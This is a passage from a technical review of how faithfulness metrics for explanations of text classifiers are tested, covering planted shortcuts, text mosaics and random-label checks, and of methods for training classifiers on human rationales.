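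*Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) instead asks the model for a counterfactual, a version of the text changed so that the prediction would be different. Feeding the counterfactual back to the model immediately shows whether the prediction changes. The paper finds that such explanations can be faithful and stay close to the original text, but each one needs checking because some do not change the prediction.

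*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, raises a more basic objection, arguing that existing faithfulness tests do not suit self-explanations at all. One reason is that a language model can give different answers and explanations each time it receives the same prompt. This is a good argument against relying on a single run, but not against the tests, since an evaluator can collect several explanations, score each one and report the spread. Removing words still shows whether the model's output depends on them, wherever the list of words came from.

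### Choosing a metric by its purpose

Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness metrics should be expected to disagree, because faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. To be faithful, an explanation must make an accurate claim about the model, but a highlight doesn't specify the claim. It could mean that the prediction depends on the highlighted words, which comprehensiveness tests, or that those words are enough to support the prediction, which sufficiency tests. The evaluator therefore has to decide what the explanation is for and justify the metric on that basis.

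When comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores for a text classifier disagree, the way the explanation will be used often indicates which matters more. If a moderator tells a user which words led to the removal of a post, the user will probably assume that the post would have been acceptable without them. Comprehensiveness tests that assumption more closely than sufficiency does, and a count of how often removing the highlighted words changes the prediction may test it more closely still. If a reviewer sees only the highlighted sentences of a long report and has to decide whether to trust the label, sufficiency matters more.

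Their own case study shows that the purpose does not always settle the matter. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these with Shapley values, which divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant among the factors. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be someone close to the approval threshold, because the notice is meant to explain why the applicant fell short. The Wells Fargo proposal allows this, although its worked example uses a much stronger applicant.

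They find no such answer for factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to the log-odds of default, but only in combination, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley calculation credits each of the first two factors with 2, so a notice limited to two reasons lists the missed payments and the recent applications. But correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would remove the full 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors would.

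Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this example but fail in another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, changing only one has no effect, so neither would appear in the notice. The same problems of dependence and redundancy make comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores disagree. The goal of helping applicants improve their chances rules out some ways of ranking factors but doesn't determine which formula to use.

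The argument explains the four-word counterexample well, since there the two metrics correctly measure two different things. It explains much less about the other disagreements, because Brandl and Eberle's ranking procedure and the supposed trade-off between comprehensiveness and sufficiency are problems of measurement and interpretation that stating a purpose would not resolve. Shanklin and colleagues do separate measurement errors from differences in what a metric is meant to measure, but they admit that some choices, such as what to replace a removed word with, could belong to either group.

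Letting the purpose decide between the scores also carries a practical risk, because an evaluator who has already seen them can probably think of a purpose that favours their preferred method. Evaluators can guard against this by writing down the intended use and the main metric before running the tests, and by also reporting the other scores.

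## Testing the metrics themselves

Stating a purpose helps an evaluator choose a metric, but it does not show that the metric works. Nobody knows the classifier's true reasons, so researchers cannot compare a metric's scores with them. Instead, some researchers check whether the metric scores real explanations above random ones, and others build data for which they know the right answer, or know that there is none.

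### Real explanations against random ones

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, define the diagnosticity of a metric F as the probability that it puts two explanations in the right order:

diagnosticity(F) = P(F rates u above v | u is more faithful than v)

To estimate it, they need pairs in which u is more faithful than v. For u they use a real attribution method, and for v they give every token a random score between 0 and 1. They cannot be certain that u is more faithful, but prove that if it is with probability above 1 − ε, the estimate is off by less than ε.

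For each pair, Chan and colleagues drew a random text and one of six attribution settings. Two were LIME and word omission, which scores a word by how far the probability falls when that word alone is deleted. The other four came from plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. Both methods produce a vector for each token, which the researchers reduced to one number by taking either its mean or its length (the L2 norm). They made 8,000 pairs for each combination of dataset and classifier, using three datasets (two of film reviews and one of news) and two classifiers (BERT and a smaller convolutional network, or CNN).

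| Metric | What it measures | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Extra runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Fall in probability without the top tokens | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | Fall in probability with only the top tokens | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | Correlation between scores and probability as tokens are added, least important first | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
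| Correlation | Correlation between each token's score and the effect of removing it | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Fraction of tokens | Share of top tokens to remove before the predicted class changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Most informative token | Whether removing the top token changes the predicted class | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency. A large part of the case for these metrics is that they need less computation than monotonicity, which is nearly as diagnostic but needs one run for every token, or 193 for an average IMDB film review. On the shorter review sentences of SST, monotonicity was the most diagnostic metric with both classifiers.

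The 8.1% in the last row is not comparable to the 50% expected from tossing a coin, because a tie counts as a failure. Removing one token seldom changes the predicted class, so the real and random explanations usually get the same score. The metric is mostly uninformative, rather than biased towards random explanations.

A 76.7% success rate is probably enough to rank a real method above random scores almost every time when comprehensiveness is averaged over hundreds of texts. Catching single bad explanations, which Chan and colleagues name as a main application, is harder because the metric fails to put the real explanation first in almost a quarter of pairs.

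The test's main weakness is that random highlights are very easy to beat. Evaluators usually want to choose between LIME and Integrated Gradients, and a metric can pass the test without being able to do that. It may not even need to measure faithfulness. On e-SNLI, LIME agreed with human highlights much better than random scores did, so AUPRC would probably be diagnostic there too, although it measures plausibility.

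The figures also depend heavily on the set-up. When Zhao and Aletras ran this test on the ordinary metrics, both scored below 40%, perhaps partly because their versions of the metrics produce more ties. They did not include LIME or word omission among their attribution methods, and comprehensiveness scored no higher than 43% with any single method. The diagnosticity of 77% therefore applies to one collection of explanations and one version of the formula.

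### Planting a shortcut

A stricter test needs a classifier whose reasons the evaluator already knows. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, produce one by planting a shortcut, a simple rule that gives away the label. The procedure is:

1. choose a rule based on tokens that do not occur in the dataset, such as "#0 means negative and #1 means positive"
2. copy some training texts, insert the tokens at random positions, and relabel the copies according to the rule
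3. train one classifier on the original data and another on the mixture, which is 20% larger
4. test both on new texts that all contain the shortcut
5. check whether each attribution method ranks the planted tokens at the top.

The fourth step justifies treating the planted tokens as the right answer. The classifiers trained on the mixture classified at least 99.7% of the shortcut texts correctly, while those trained on the original data classified 50% correctly, so nothing else in the texts predicted the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points on average.

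They tried three rules. In the first, a single token decides the label. In the second, #0 or #1 decides the label only if a third special token is also present. In the third, both #0 and #1 are present and their order decides the label. For the second and third rules, they also inserted single special tokens into ordinary training texts, so that the classifier could not identify a planted text from one token alone.

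Precision here is the share of planted tokens that a method ranks in the top one (for the first rule) or the top two (for the others). These are some of the results for BERT on SST-2:

| Method and setting | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
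| Integrated Gradients, mask-token baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME, words replaced by the "unknown" token | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| LIME, words replaced by the mask token | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

The methods in the first two rows use the same gradients and differ only in how they reduce the vector to a number. With the mean, positive and negative entries cancel, and the method misses the decisive token more than half the time. For Integrated Gradients, the choice of baseline matters almost as much, but increasing the number of steps along the path from 100 to 1,000 made little difference. LIME improved a good deal with 1,000 altered texts instead of 100. A poor result for "Integrated Gradients" is therefore hard to interpret if the paper doesn't report these settings.

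The methods ranked differently on another classifier. With an LSTM on the same data, the L2 norm found only about half of the planted tokens under the two-token rules. Multiplying the gradient by the input did as badly as Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline on BERT, but had a precision of 1.00, 0.76 and 0.92 on the LSTM. Success on the single-token rule was also a poor predictor of success on the others. On IMDB, the same method's precision fell from 1.00 to 0.35 when the token's effect depended on its context.

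These results also show that a method can do far better than random highlights and still be unreliable. The mean gradient, one of the six settings that Chan and colleagues treat as relatively faithful, reached 0.41, while random scores found the single token about 6% of the time. At 0.41, the mean gradient would still mislead a developer more often than not.

Bastings and colleagues tested attribution methods, but an evaluator can extend their experiment to comprehensiveness and sufficiency by scoring the planted tokens as a rationale and checking that they score better than other rationales of the same length. The planted label is random, so it matches the review's own sentiment in about half of the texts. If the evaluator deletes #1 from a favourable review, the classifier will probably still predict "positive", and comprehensiveness will be close to 0 for an explanation known to be correct.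 Bastings and colleagues also built test texts in which the planted label always contradicts the original one (the attribution results were very similar), and those are the right texts for testing the metrics.

The test has other limits. The planted tokens are strange, and a method might rank them highly for that reason rather than for their influence. Running the method on the classifier trained without the shortcut would help detect this, since the tokens should matter much less there. All the published scores come from a single training run. A classifier that depends on one or two decisive tokens is also an easy case. A method that fails here deserves little trust, but passing doesn't show that it would work on a review with many weak clues.

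### Textual mosaics

*TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) joins two or four texts into a mosaic without planting anything in them. Half the texts come from a target class and half from other classes, in random order. For example, a mosaic might consist of "The acting is wonderful" and "The script is dull". If the target is "positive", the evidence for it should be in the first sentence and the evidence against it in the second. This method requires no human highlights, and it works even when a classifier uses words that no annotator would mark, because those words still belong to one of the texts.

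The score is the share of all attribution that falls on the correct side:

TextFocus = (P_target + N_other) / (P_target + N_other + P_other + N_target)

P is the sum of the positive scores and N is the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones, each divided by the length of its text. If the four terms are 0.60, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.05, the score is 0.90. The published formula leaves the negative totals negative, presumably through a slip in the notation, which would give 1.00 here. Scores unrelated to the classes should average 0.5.

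Mariotti and colleagues checked this with Integrated Gradients, which scored about 0.51 on a network with random parameters and 0.91 on a trained one. They then compared six attribution methods on three DistilBERT classifiers:

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Emotion (tweets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| Four others | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

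The four others include the plain gradient, which had near-perfect results in the shortcut test when used with the L2 norm. Mariotti and colleagues instead used the mean, which also did badly with planted shortcuts, because TextFocus requires negative scores as well as positive ones. The L2 norm is never negative, so it cannot show whether a word counted for or against a class. This limitation is acceptable for a developer looking for a suspicious word, but probably not for a moderator explaining a decision.

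The mosaic test is coarse, because a method that spread its positive scores evenly over "The acting is wonderful" would do as well as one that picked out "wonderful". The assumption about where the evidence lies can also fail, since a favourable review may contain a complaint. Mariotti and colleagues reduce this problem by using only texts that the classifier labels correctly when given individually. Scores were lower and more variable on misclassified texts, though still fairly high. A mosaic of contradictory reviews is also an unusual input. Swapping the order of the sentences did not change the results significantly, which suggests that position matters little, but the classifier may still process a mosaic differently from a single review.

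### Classifiers with nothing to explain

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp and colleagues tested attribution methods on data with no correct explanation. They generated sequences of 20 tokens, such as random strings of full stops and commas, and assigned the labels at random. Since no token or position could predict the label, an unbiased method should rank each position, and each kind of token, first about equally often over many texts. They trained BERT and ModernBERT ten times each on three such datasets and recorded which token each of six attribution methods ranked highest.

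The plain gradient had the strongest preference for particular positions in most comparisons, often the start of the text. Kamp and colleagues measured this preference as the distance from an even spread, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the full stops and commas, the plain gradient scored 0.53 with BERT and 0.66 with ModernBERT, compared with 0.11 and 0.16 for Integrated Gradients. Some of this preference may come from the classifiers, which can have biases of their own even when there is nothing to learn. But the methods differed on the same trained classifier, so the classifier cannot be the only source.

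They then tested whether comprehensiveness and sufficiency would reveal the plain gradient's weakness, using a dataset in which each text contained the same punctuation marks in a different order. With BERT, the plain gradient's distance for position was 0.44, while no other method's exceeded 0.31. Its comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores did not reflect this difference. Comprehensiveness was between 0.00 and 0.01 for every method on both classifiers, and sufficiency was between −0.07 and 0.00.

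Kamp and colleagues conclude that the two metrics cannot detect such biases in classifiers that have not learned their task. I agree, but the scores were not wrong. If removing any token leaves the probability almost unchanged, comprehensiveness should be close to 0 for every explanation. Sufficiency can mislead when read alone, since a score of 0.00 normally indicates an excellent rationale. Kamp and colleagues suggest instead using near-zero scores on both metrics as a check on the classifier.

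They describe the metrics in terms of the correct label's probability. With random labels, that probability would average one half on any input, so both metrics would average about 0 for any classifier. The −0.07 suggests that they used the predicted class instead. Either way, the experiment covers only the extreme case of random labels. Kamp and colleagues expect the metrics to be partly reliable for classifiers that have partly learned a task, but nobody has yet shown how much a classifier must learn before the scores become useful.

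### The circularity objection

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that a removal metric is itself an attribution method, so a high score shows only that two attribution methods agree. For example, when the rationale is a single token, comprehensiveness is exactly the score that word omission (also called leave-one-out or occlusion) gives that token. LIME, which also works by deleting words, would have an unfair advantage under such a metric.

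The diagnosticity experiment contains a clear case of this, which Chan and colleagues do not discuss. Their correlation metric compares a method's scores with the effect of removing each token, and word omission uses those same effects as its scores. Word omission therefore gets a perfect correlation on every text, and it supplied about one-sixth of the supposedly faithful explanations. Excluding those explanations, the metric's diagnosticity on BERT would fall from 67% to about 60%.

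Ju and colleagues tested the objection with three attribution methods on a BERT sentiment classifier. Leave-one-out deletes a word. Marg replaces it with likely alternatives and averages the results. HEDGE scores a phrase by replacing all the other words with padding tokens. They then scored each method with three versions of AOPC (higher is better):

| Method | Delete important words | Replace important words with likely ones | Pad unimportant words |
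|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |

Each attribution method scores best under the version of the metric that most resembles it. Ju and colleagues conclude that evaluators should not use such metrics to compare attribution methods.

The table supports a weaker conclusion. Marg's lead in the second column is only 0.013. The test in the third column keeps the important words and pads the rest, so it is closer to sufficiency than to comprehensiveness, and those two measures can legitimately favour different explanations. The first column is the most worrying, because leave-one-out's clear lead there disappears when only the replacement changes.

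The best reply to the objection starts, like the argument of Shanklin and colleagues, from what an explanation is meant to show. If it is meant to show that the prediction depends on the highlighted words, removing them tests this directly. A method that estimates the effects of removal should then do well, and its resemblance to the metric is no reason for suspicion. Comprehensiveness can also reveal errors in leave-one-out, the method it resembles. When two words of praise are redundant, leave-one-out gives both a score of 0, but deleting them together shows that the scores were wrong.

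The reply fails when readers take a highlight to show which words the classifier relied on in the original text, as they usually do, rather than how it behaves when words are removed. LIME and comprehensiveness both remove words, so they can share the same errors on the altered texts. Their agreement is then weak evidence about the original text, unless the evaluator removes words in a different way from LIME.

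A metric can have the same circularity even if it removes nothing from the text. Sarpong and Commey describe a metric that checks whether the attribution scores add up to the difference between the classifier's output on the text and on a baseline. Integrated Gradients always passes because its formula guarantees this sum.

Circularity can also arise across studies. Tropeano and colleagues chose LIME and Kernel SHAP for their pruning experiments partly because such methods tend to do well on faithfulness tests, a claim for which they cited ERASER. They then scored the methods with ERASER's metrics. This does little harm in their case because they compared language models and kept the attribution methods fixed. In a comparison of attribution methods, it would favour those that had already scored well on the same metrics.

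Known-answer tests answer part of the objection, because the evaluator scores the highlights without removing any words. LIME did well on both planted shortcuts and mosaics, so its good comprehensiveness scores cannot be due only to the fact that LIME and comprehensiveness both delete words. But the L2 norm of the gradient, which is computed without deleting words, clearly beat LIME on BERT under every two-token rule. If comprehensiveness ranked LIME above the gradient norm on those same texts, that would be good evidence of the bias Ju and colleagues describe. Neither Bastings and colleagues nor Mariotti and colleagues made this comparison.

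Testing comprehensiveness would not take much work. An evaluator could train a copy of the classifier with a planted shortcut, rank several attribution methods by precision and by comprehensiveness, and see whether the two rankings agree. Chan and colleagues propose a similar test with models such as linear regression, whose weights are a faithful explanation. Comprehensiveness passes on the simple linear models of Edin and colleagues, but their model with redundant words is a harder case.

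Agreement on a planted rule would still be evidence only about a classifier with one or two decisive tokens. The differences between BERT and the LSTM are a reason not to assume that it holds for other classifiers. These tests also cannot settle what a highlight should mean. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a metric can reliably measure something that is not the right thing to require of an explanation.

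## Ways to train a classifier on human rationales

Human rationales can be used to train a classifier as well as to score its explanations. Rationale supervision adds a term to the training loss that pushes some part of the model towards the words people marked. Developers hope the classifier will then rely on better evidence and produce highlights that make more sense to readers. The techniques differ in which part of the model they target, and a loss applied to one part doesn't necessarily change how the rest of the model reaches its decision.

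| Technique | What annotators supply | What their marks act on directly |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast examples | Marked passages | The weights of a linear classifier |
| Supervised selection | Marked tokens or sentences | The choice of text used for the prediction |
| Supervised attention | Marked tokens, at least for some classes | The attention weights |
| Masked rationale prediction | Marked tokens | The network's parameters before it learns the task |
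| Joint objectives | Marked tokens for some or all texts | A separate output that scores tokens |

### Early methods

Zaidan and colleagues used their contrast examples to train a support vector machine, a linear classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. Let w be the classifier's weights, x the features of a review, v the features that remain after deleting one highlighted passage, and y the correct label, +1 or −1. For every highlighted passage, they added the requirement

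y × (w·x − w·v) ≥ μ

where μ sets how far the score must fall. Training can violate a requirement at a cost, so one odd highlight cannot make the problem unsolvable. If the features are word counts, w·x − w·v is simply the total weight of the deleted words. The human marks therefore act directly on what the classifier uses.

Neural networks have no such simple link between a word and a weight. According to DeYoung and colleagues, Zhang, Marshall and Wallace (2016) trained a convolutional network, which reads short runs of neighbouring words, to identify both the label and the sentences that support it. Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) found that people preferred this network's highlights when its training had included human rationales, which is evidence of plausibility but not of faithfulness. Glockner and colleagues list this work and that of Zaidan and colleagues among the methods that use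 rationales without ensuring faithfulness.

### Supervised selection

In a select-then-predict model, the obvious part to supervise is the selector. It gives each token t a probability p_t of being selected, and annotators supply r_t, which is 1 for a marked token and 0 otherwise. The extra loss is the binary cross-entropy

−Σ [r_t log p_t + (1 − r_t) log(1 − p_t)]

which DeYoung and colleagues added to the prediction loss and the usual penalties on the length and scatter of the selection. Without this term, the selector learns by trial and error. It samples a selection, and training makes that selection more likely if the predictor did well with it. With the term, it gets direct feedback on every token.

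They trained the model of Lei and colleagues both ways. The arrows run from the version without human rationales to the version with them:

| Dataset | Task score | IOU-F1 | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 0.903 → 0.917 | 0.261 → 0.693 | 0.379 → 0.692 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.920 → 0.914 | 0.012 → 0.124 | 0.322 → 0.285 |
| FEVER | 0.718 → 0.719 | 0.000 → 0.218 | 0.000 → 0.234 |
| MultiRC | 0.648 → 0.655 | 0.000 → 0.271 | 0.000 → 0.456 |
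| CoS-E | 0.476 → 0.477 | 0.000 → 0.255 | 0.000 → 0.331 |

On BoolQ and Evidence Inference, the supervised and unsupervised models both scored 0 on both plausibility metrics. The unsupervised model's zeros on MultiRC and CoS-E exaggerate the benefit of supervision, because trial-and-error training had failed on those datasets. The e-SNLI result is the most convincing evidence for supervision, because the unsupervised model worked there and supervision still more than doubled its IOU-F1. On Movie Reviews, supervision produced better spans but a lower token F1.

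Supervising the rationales hardly changed the task scores. On FEVER, the unsupervised selector picked essentially none of the text that annotators had marked, yet the model classified claims as well as the supervised version did. Some FEVER claims contain phrases that give away the label, so a predictor that reads the claim may not need much evidence. DeYoung and colleagues did not report comprehensiveness or sufficiency for these models because they regard them as faithful by construction. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether supervision made the rationales more or less faithful.

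Their BERT pipeline trains the selector on human-marked sentences and a random sample of unmarked ones, and separately trains the classifier on the marked sentences. This avoids trial and error, but at test time the classifier receives the selector's choices instead of the human ones. On e-SNLI, the pipeline's highlights were about as good as those of the supervised select-then-predict model (an IOU-F1 of 0.704 against 0.693), but its task score was only 0.733 against 0.917. This may be because the classifier learned to infer labels from the position of e-SNLI's human highlights, and then failed when the selector made mistakes.

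Glockner and colleagues found a way to choose sentences without trial and error. Their model turns each document into many short inputs, each combining the claim or question with one sentence, plus one input with no sentence at all. In training it does the following:

1. run BERT on every short input, giving a score for each class and a prediction loss l_i
2. take the highest class score as the confidence c_i
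3. turn the confidences into weights, w_i = exp(c_i / τ) / Σ exp(c_j / τ), where a smaller τ concentrates the weight on fewer sentences
4. minimise Σ w_i × l_i.

The total loss is small only if the model is most confident on sentences that lead to the correct label. At test time, the model outputs the prediction from its most confident sentence and shows that sentence as the rationale. Human rationales are optional. When they are available, a binary cross-entropy term raises the correct class's score on marked sentences and lowers the highest class score on unmarked ones.

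| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary BERT | Accuracy, without → with human rationales | Sentence F1, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.2 | 90.1 → 90.7 | 79.7 → 91.9 |
| MultiRC | 67.7 | 66.8 → 69.1 | 21.4 → 46.1 |
| Movie Reviews | 90.1 | 60.6 → 85.8 | 40.4 → 72.6 |

Supervision made the largest difference on film reviews. Critics often praise the actors and then pan the film, so a single sentence can point clearly to the wrong label. The unsupervised model had no way to identify which sentence gave the verdict. On MultiRC, supervision mainly prevented failures. One of the three unsupervised runs never picked a marked sentence.

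The MultiRC results also suggest that supervision can reduce faithfulness. Among answers that the model correctly called false, the share of selected sentences that annotators had marked rose from 36% to 80% with supervision. But an ordinary BERT classifier still recognised 82% of false answers after Glockner and colleagues deleted all the marked sentences, because it could call an answer false when nothing supported it. Supervision therefore taught the model to select sentences that the task didn't require.

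A version that could select two sentences gave a similar result. It chose only one sentence 99% of the time when trained without human rationales, but chose two 51% of the time when trained with them. Glockner and colleagues examined cases where the supervised model added a sentence to the one the unsupervised model chose. When the supervised model predicted "true", the shared sentence alone produced the same prediction 97% of the time, and the added sentence alone only 51%. For "false", the added sentence seemed to matter more (99.5% against 79%), but an irrelevant sentence would probably also produce "false". They conclude that supervised models may select some text because it reduces the rationale loss, rather than because it helps solve the task.

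### Supervised attention

Selection changes the architecture of the classifier. Supervised attention keeps an ordinary classifier and trains its attention weights to resemble the human marks. Mathew and colleagues introduced this approach to hate speech detection together with the HateXplain dataset. They average the annotators' marks for each token and convert the averages m_t into a target distribution:

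target_t = exp(m_t / T) / Σ exp(m_s / T)

One way to train a classifier on human rationales is to average the annotators' marks into a single target and add a loss, which is the cross-entropy between this target and the model's attention weights. *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026), a follow-up to *HateXplain*, also averages the marks into a single target for hateful posts.

The temperature T strongly affects the attention targets. Suppose three annotators highlight a five-word post, and the words receive 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0 marks. With T = 1, the targets are 0.34, 0.24, 0.17, 0.12 and 0.12, so the two unmarked words together still get about a quarter of the attention. With T = 0.2, the targets are 0.81, 0.15, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01, so the word that one annotator marked gets almost none. Normal posts have no highlights, so an implementer must either give them a target, such as equal weight on every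 token, or exclude them from this loss.

In *Why Is It Hate Speech?*, Kim, Lee and Sohn (2022) use the marks before the classifier learns its task. Their method, masked rationale prediction, adds a second vector to each token's usual one to indicate whether annotators marked it. The method replaces some of these mark vectors with zeros, and BERT has to predict the missing marks from the words and the remaining marks. In the ten-word film review, it might see that "wonderful" is marked and have to predict that "funny" is too. The loss counts only the hidden positions. Developers then train the same network to classify posts, without giving it any marks. This last stage doesn't train the attention weights to match the marks, so the method affects the weights the classifier starts from but doesn't directly constrain its explanations.

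Supervised Rational Attention, the method in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, is much more direct. BERT has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads that combine information from the tokens in parallel. It predicts the label from a special classification token at the start of the text. Eilertsen and colleagues take the weights that this token gives to the others in a single head, rescale them to add up to 1, and compare them with the human marks:

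loss = classification cross-entropy + α × (1/L) × Σ (a_i − r_i)²

Here L is the number of tokens, excluding padding, a_i is the attention on token i, and r_i is 1 if the combined human reference includes that token and 0 otherwise. The second term applies only to offensive and hateful posts with highlights. They set α to 10 and use layer 8 and head 7, counting from 0.

The attention term usually cannot reach 0, because the weights add up to 1 while the marks add up to the number of marked tokens. The loss is still lowest when the attention is divided equally among the marked tokens. If annotators marked five of 25 tokens, for example, each marked token would get 0.2 and the loss would be 0.128. A loss that stays above 0 is therefore not in itself a sign of failure.

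Eilertsen and colleagues compare their results with the published scores of the earlier methods. In every row, the highlights come from the model's attention:

| Classifier | Macro F1 | IOU-F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.614 | 0.167 | 0.369 | 0.643 | 0.278 | −0.001 |
| Recurrent network, HateXplain loss | 0.629 | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.841 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
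| BERT | 0.674 | 0.130 | 0.497 | 0.778 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT, HateXplain loss | 0.687 | 0.120 | 0.411 | 0.626 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| BERT, masked rationale prediction | 0.699 | 0.141 | 0.504 | 0.745 | 0.479 | 0.067 |
| BERT, Supervised Rational Attention | 0.682 | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.417 | −0.013 |

The HateXplain loss was meant to make attention more like the human marks. It worked on the recurrent network, an older design that reads text one word at a time, but with BERT it lowered all three plausibility scores. This could happen if the highlights came partly from attention heads that the loss did not train, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm it. Masked rationale prediction had the best classification score and changed the highlights only slightly.

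Supervised Rational Attention has the highest IOU-F1, 2.4 times that of the next best method, but its AUPRC is slightly below that of ordinary BERT. AUPRC is the only one of the three plausibility metrics that needs no cut-off, so much of the advantage over earlier methods may come from how each study turned attention weights into a rationale, or from differences in their code for IOU-F1.

The comparison within the study is more reliable. With α = 0, the chosen head had an IOU-F1 of 0.019 and a token F1 of 0.122. Even α = 0.05 raised these to 0.397 and 0.540, and α = 100 raised them to 0.572 and 0.678. Macro F1 stayed between 0.67 and 0.69 throughout. The choice of head made almost no difference, since all 12 heads in layer 8 reached an IOU-F1 between 0.53 and 0.55.

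Eilertsen and colleagues present this stability as a strength, and it is convenient for developers. But if almost any head can learn to reproduce the human marks without affecting classification, the decision may not depend much on that head, because information can reach the classification token through the others. Eilertsen and colleagues do not report faithfulness scores for α = 0, which would have shown whether supervision changed them.

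One of their examples supports this interpretation. In a post that uses a reclaimed slur in a friendly way, the trained head put over 99% of its attention on the slur, while the classifier correctly predicted "normal". They see this as the model understanding an identity term in context. But a highlighted slur makes little sense as an explanation of the label "normal". The head seems to have learned which words annotators tend to mark, regardless of the classifier's prediction.

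On HateBRXplain, too, the more plausible explanations were not more faithful on every metric. With a Portuguese version of BERT, Supervised Rational Attention had a higher token F1 than LIME applied to an ordinarily trained classifier of the same type (0.745 against 0.670), but half the comprehensiveness (0.454 against 0.909). Its sufficiency was better (−0.036 against 0.024). These are raw scores from different classifiers, which limits the comparison, but the difference in comprehensiveness is large.

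### Supervised gradients

Attribution scores can be a training target in the same way. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* computes the classifier's Integrated Gradients during training and adds their squared distance from target scores to the loss. The target could be a human mask, but to avoid annotation, the paper combines scores from a large language model with Integrated Gradients from a copy of the classifier trained normally.

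On the full Banking77 dataset, accuracy rose from 92.6% to 93.5%. Comprehensiveness, as a percentage of the original probability, rose from 56.7 to 68.2, and sufficiency improved from 35.9 to 24.0. Part of this gain required no outside knowledge, since comprehensiveness still rose to 61.8 and sufficiency improved to 32.8 when the target consisted only of the ordinary copy's Integrated Gradients. Training on human rationales could therefore improve faithfulness scores for reasons unrelated to what the annotators marked, so a target without human input is a useful comparison.

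### Training on the faithfulness metrics

None of these losses directly rewards high comprehensiveness or low sufficiency. *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2021) adds that reward. Its system has a classifier and an extractor, a network that gives each token an importance score. The two can be separate or share most of their layers.

To turn the metrics into losses, UNIREX replaces probabilities with cross-entropy, written CE, which is −log of the probability of the correct label:

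comprehensiveness loss = max(−m, CE(full text) − CE(text without rationale)) + m

sufficiency loss = max(−m, CE(rationale only) − CE(full text)) + m

It uses the correct label because the predicted label changes during training. The margin m stops the classifier from lowering its loss indefinitely by becoming more wrong on texts whose rationales have been removed.

In the film review example, the probability of "positive" is 0.90 for the full text, 0.35 without the rationale and 0.80 with only the rationale. The cross-entropies are 0.11, 1.05 and 0.22. With m = 0.1, the comprehensiveness loss is 0, so it has no effect on training. The sufficiency loss is 0.22, so training makes the classifier more confident when its input is only "wonderful" and "funny". UNIREX averages both losses over the same five rationale lengths as ERASER.

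The complete objective adds these two losses and a plausibility loss to the classification loss, each with its own weight. The plausibility loss is the same binary cross-entropy that a supervised selector uses. The paper's printed formula includes only the marked tokens, so an extractor trained on it could score perfectly by marking every token. An implementer also needs the term for unmarked tokens.

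Choosing the top tokens is an all-or-nothing step with no useful gradient, so the faithfulness losses train the classifier but not the extractor's scoring layer, which learns only from human marks. Both kinds of loss change any layers the two networks share. The extractor learns to highlight what people would highlight, and the classifier learns to behave as if those words mattered, which reverses the usual relationship between a classifier and its explanation.

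A classifier that really comes to rely on the marked words would be a success. The danger is that it learns only how to respond to incomplete texts. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues' own tests on SST show that this can happen. In some of them, they replaced the extractor with a fixed rule and trained the classifier to make the resulting rationales look faithful:

| Training | Rationale | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
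|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Integrated Gradients | 0.119 | 0.258 |
| Faithfulness losses | Random tokens | 0.171 | 0.327 |
| Faithfulness losses | Words that people marked | 0.232 | 0.249 |
| Faithfulness losses | Words that people did not mark | 0.242 | 0.357 |
| Faithfulness losses | Integrated Gradients | 0.292 | 0.171 |
| Plausibility loss | Extractor | 0.142 | 0.255 |
| All losses, separate networks | Extractor | 0.319 | 0.167 |
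| All losses, shared layers | Extractor | 0.302 | 0.113 |

After this training, random tokens had higher comprehensiveness than Integrated Gradients had on an ordinary classifier. A classifier cannot rely specifically on tokens that someone will later pick at random, so it had probably learned to lose confidence whenever words were missing. This is a mild, unintended version of the wrapper that Hsia and colleagues built. The words people marked scored no better on comprehensiveness than the words they left unmarked. Sufficiency did distinguish the good rationales from the bad ones, so there is strong reason to report both metrics for any classifier trained this way. The Integrated Gradients baseline was also weak because, to save time, it used three steps along the path instead of the default 50.

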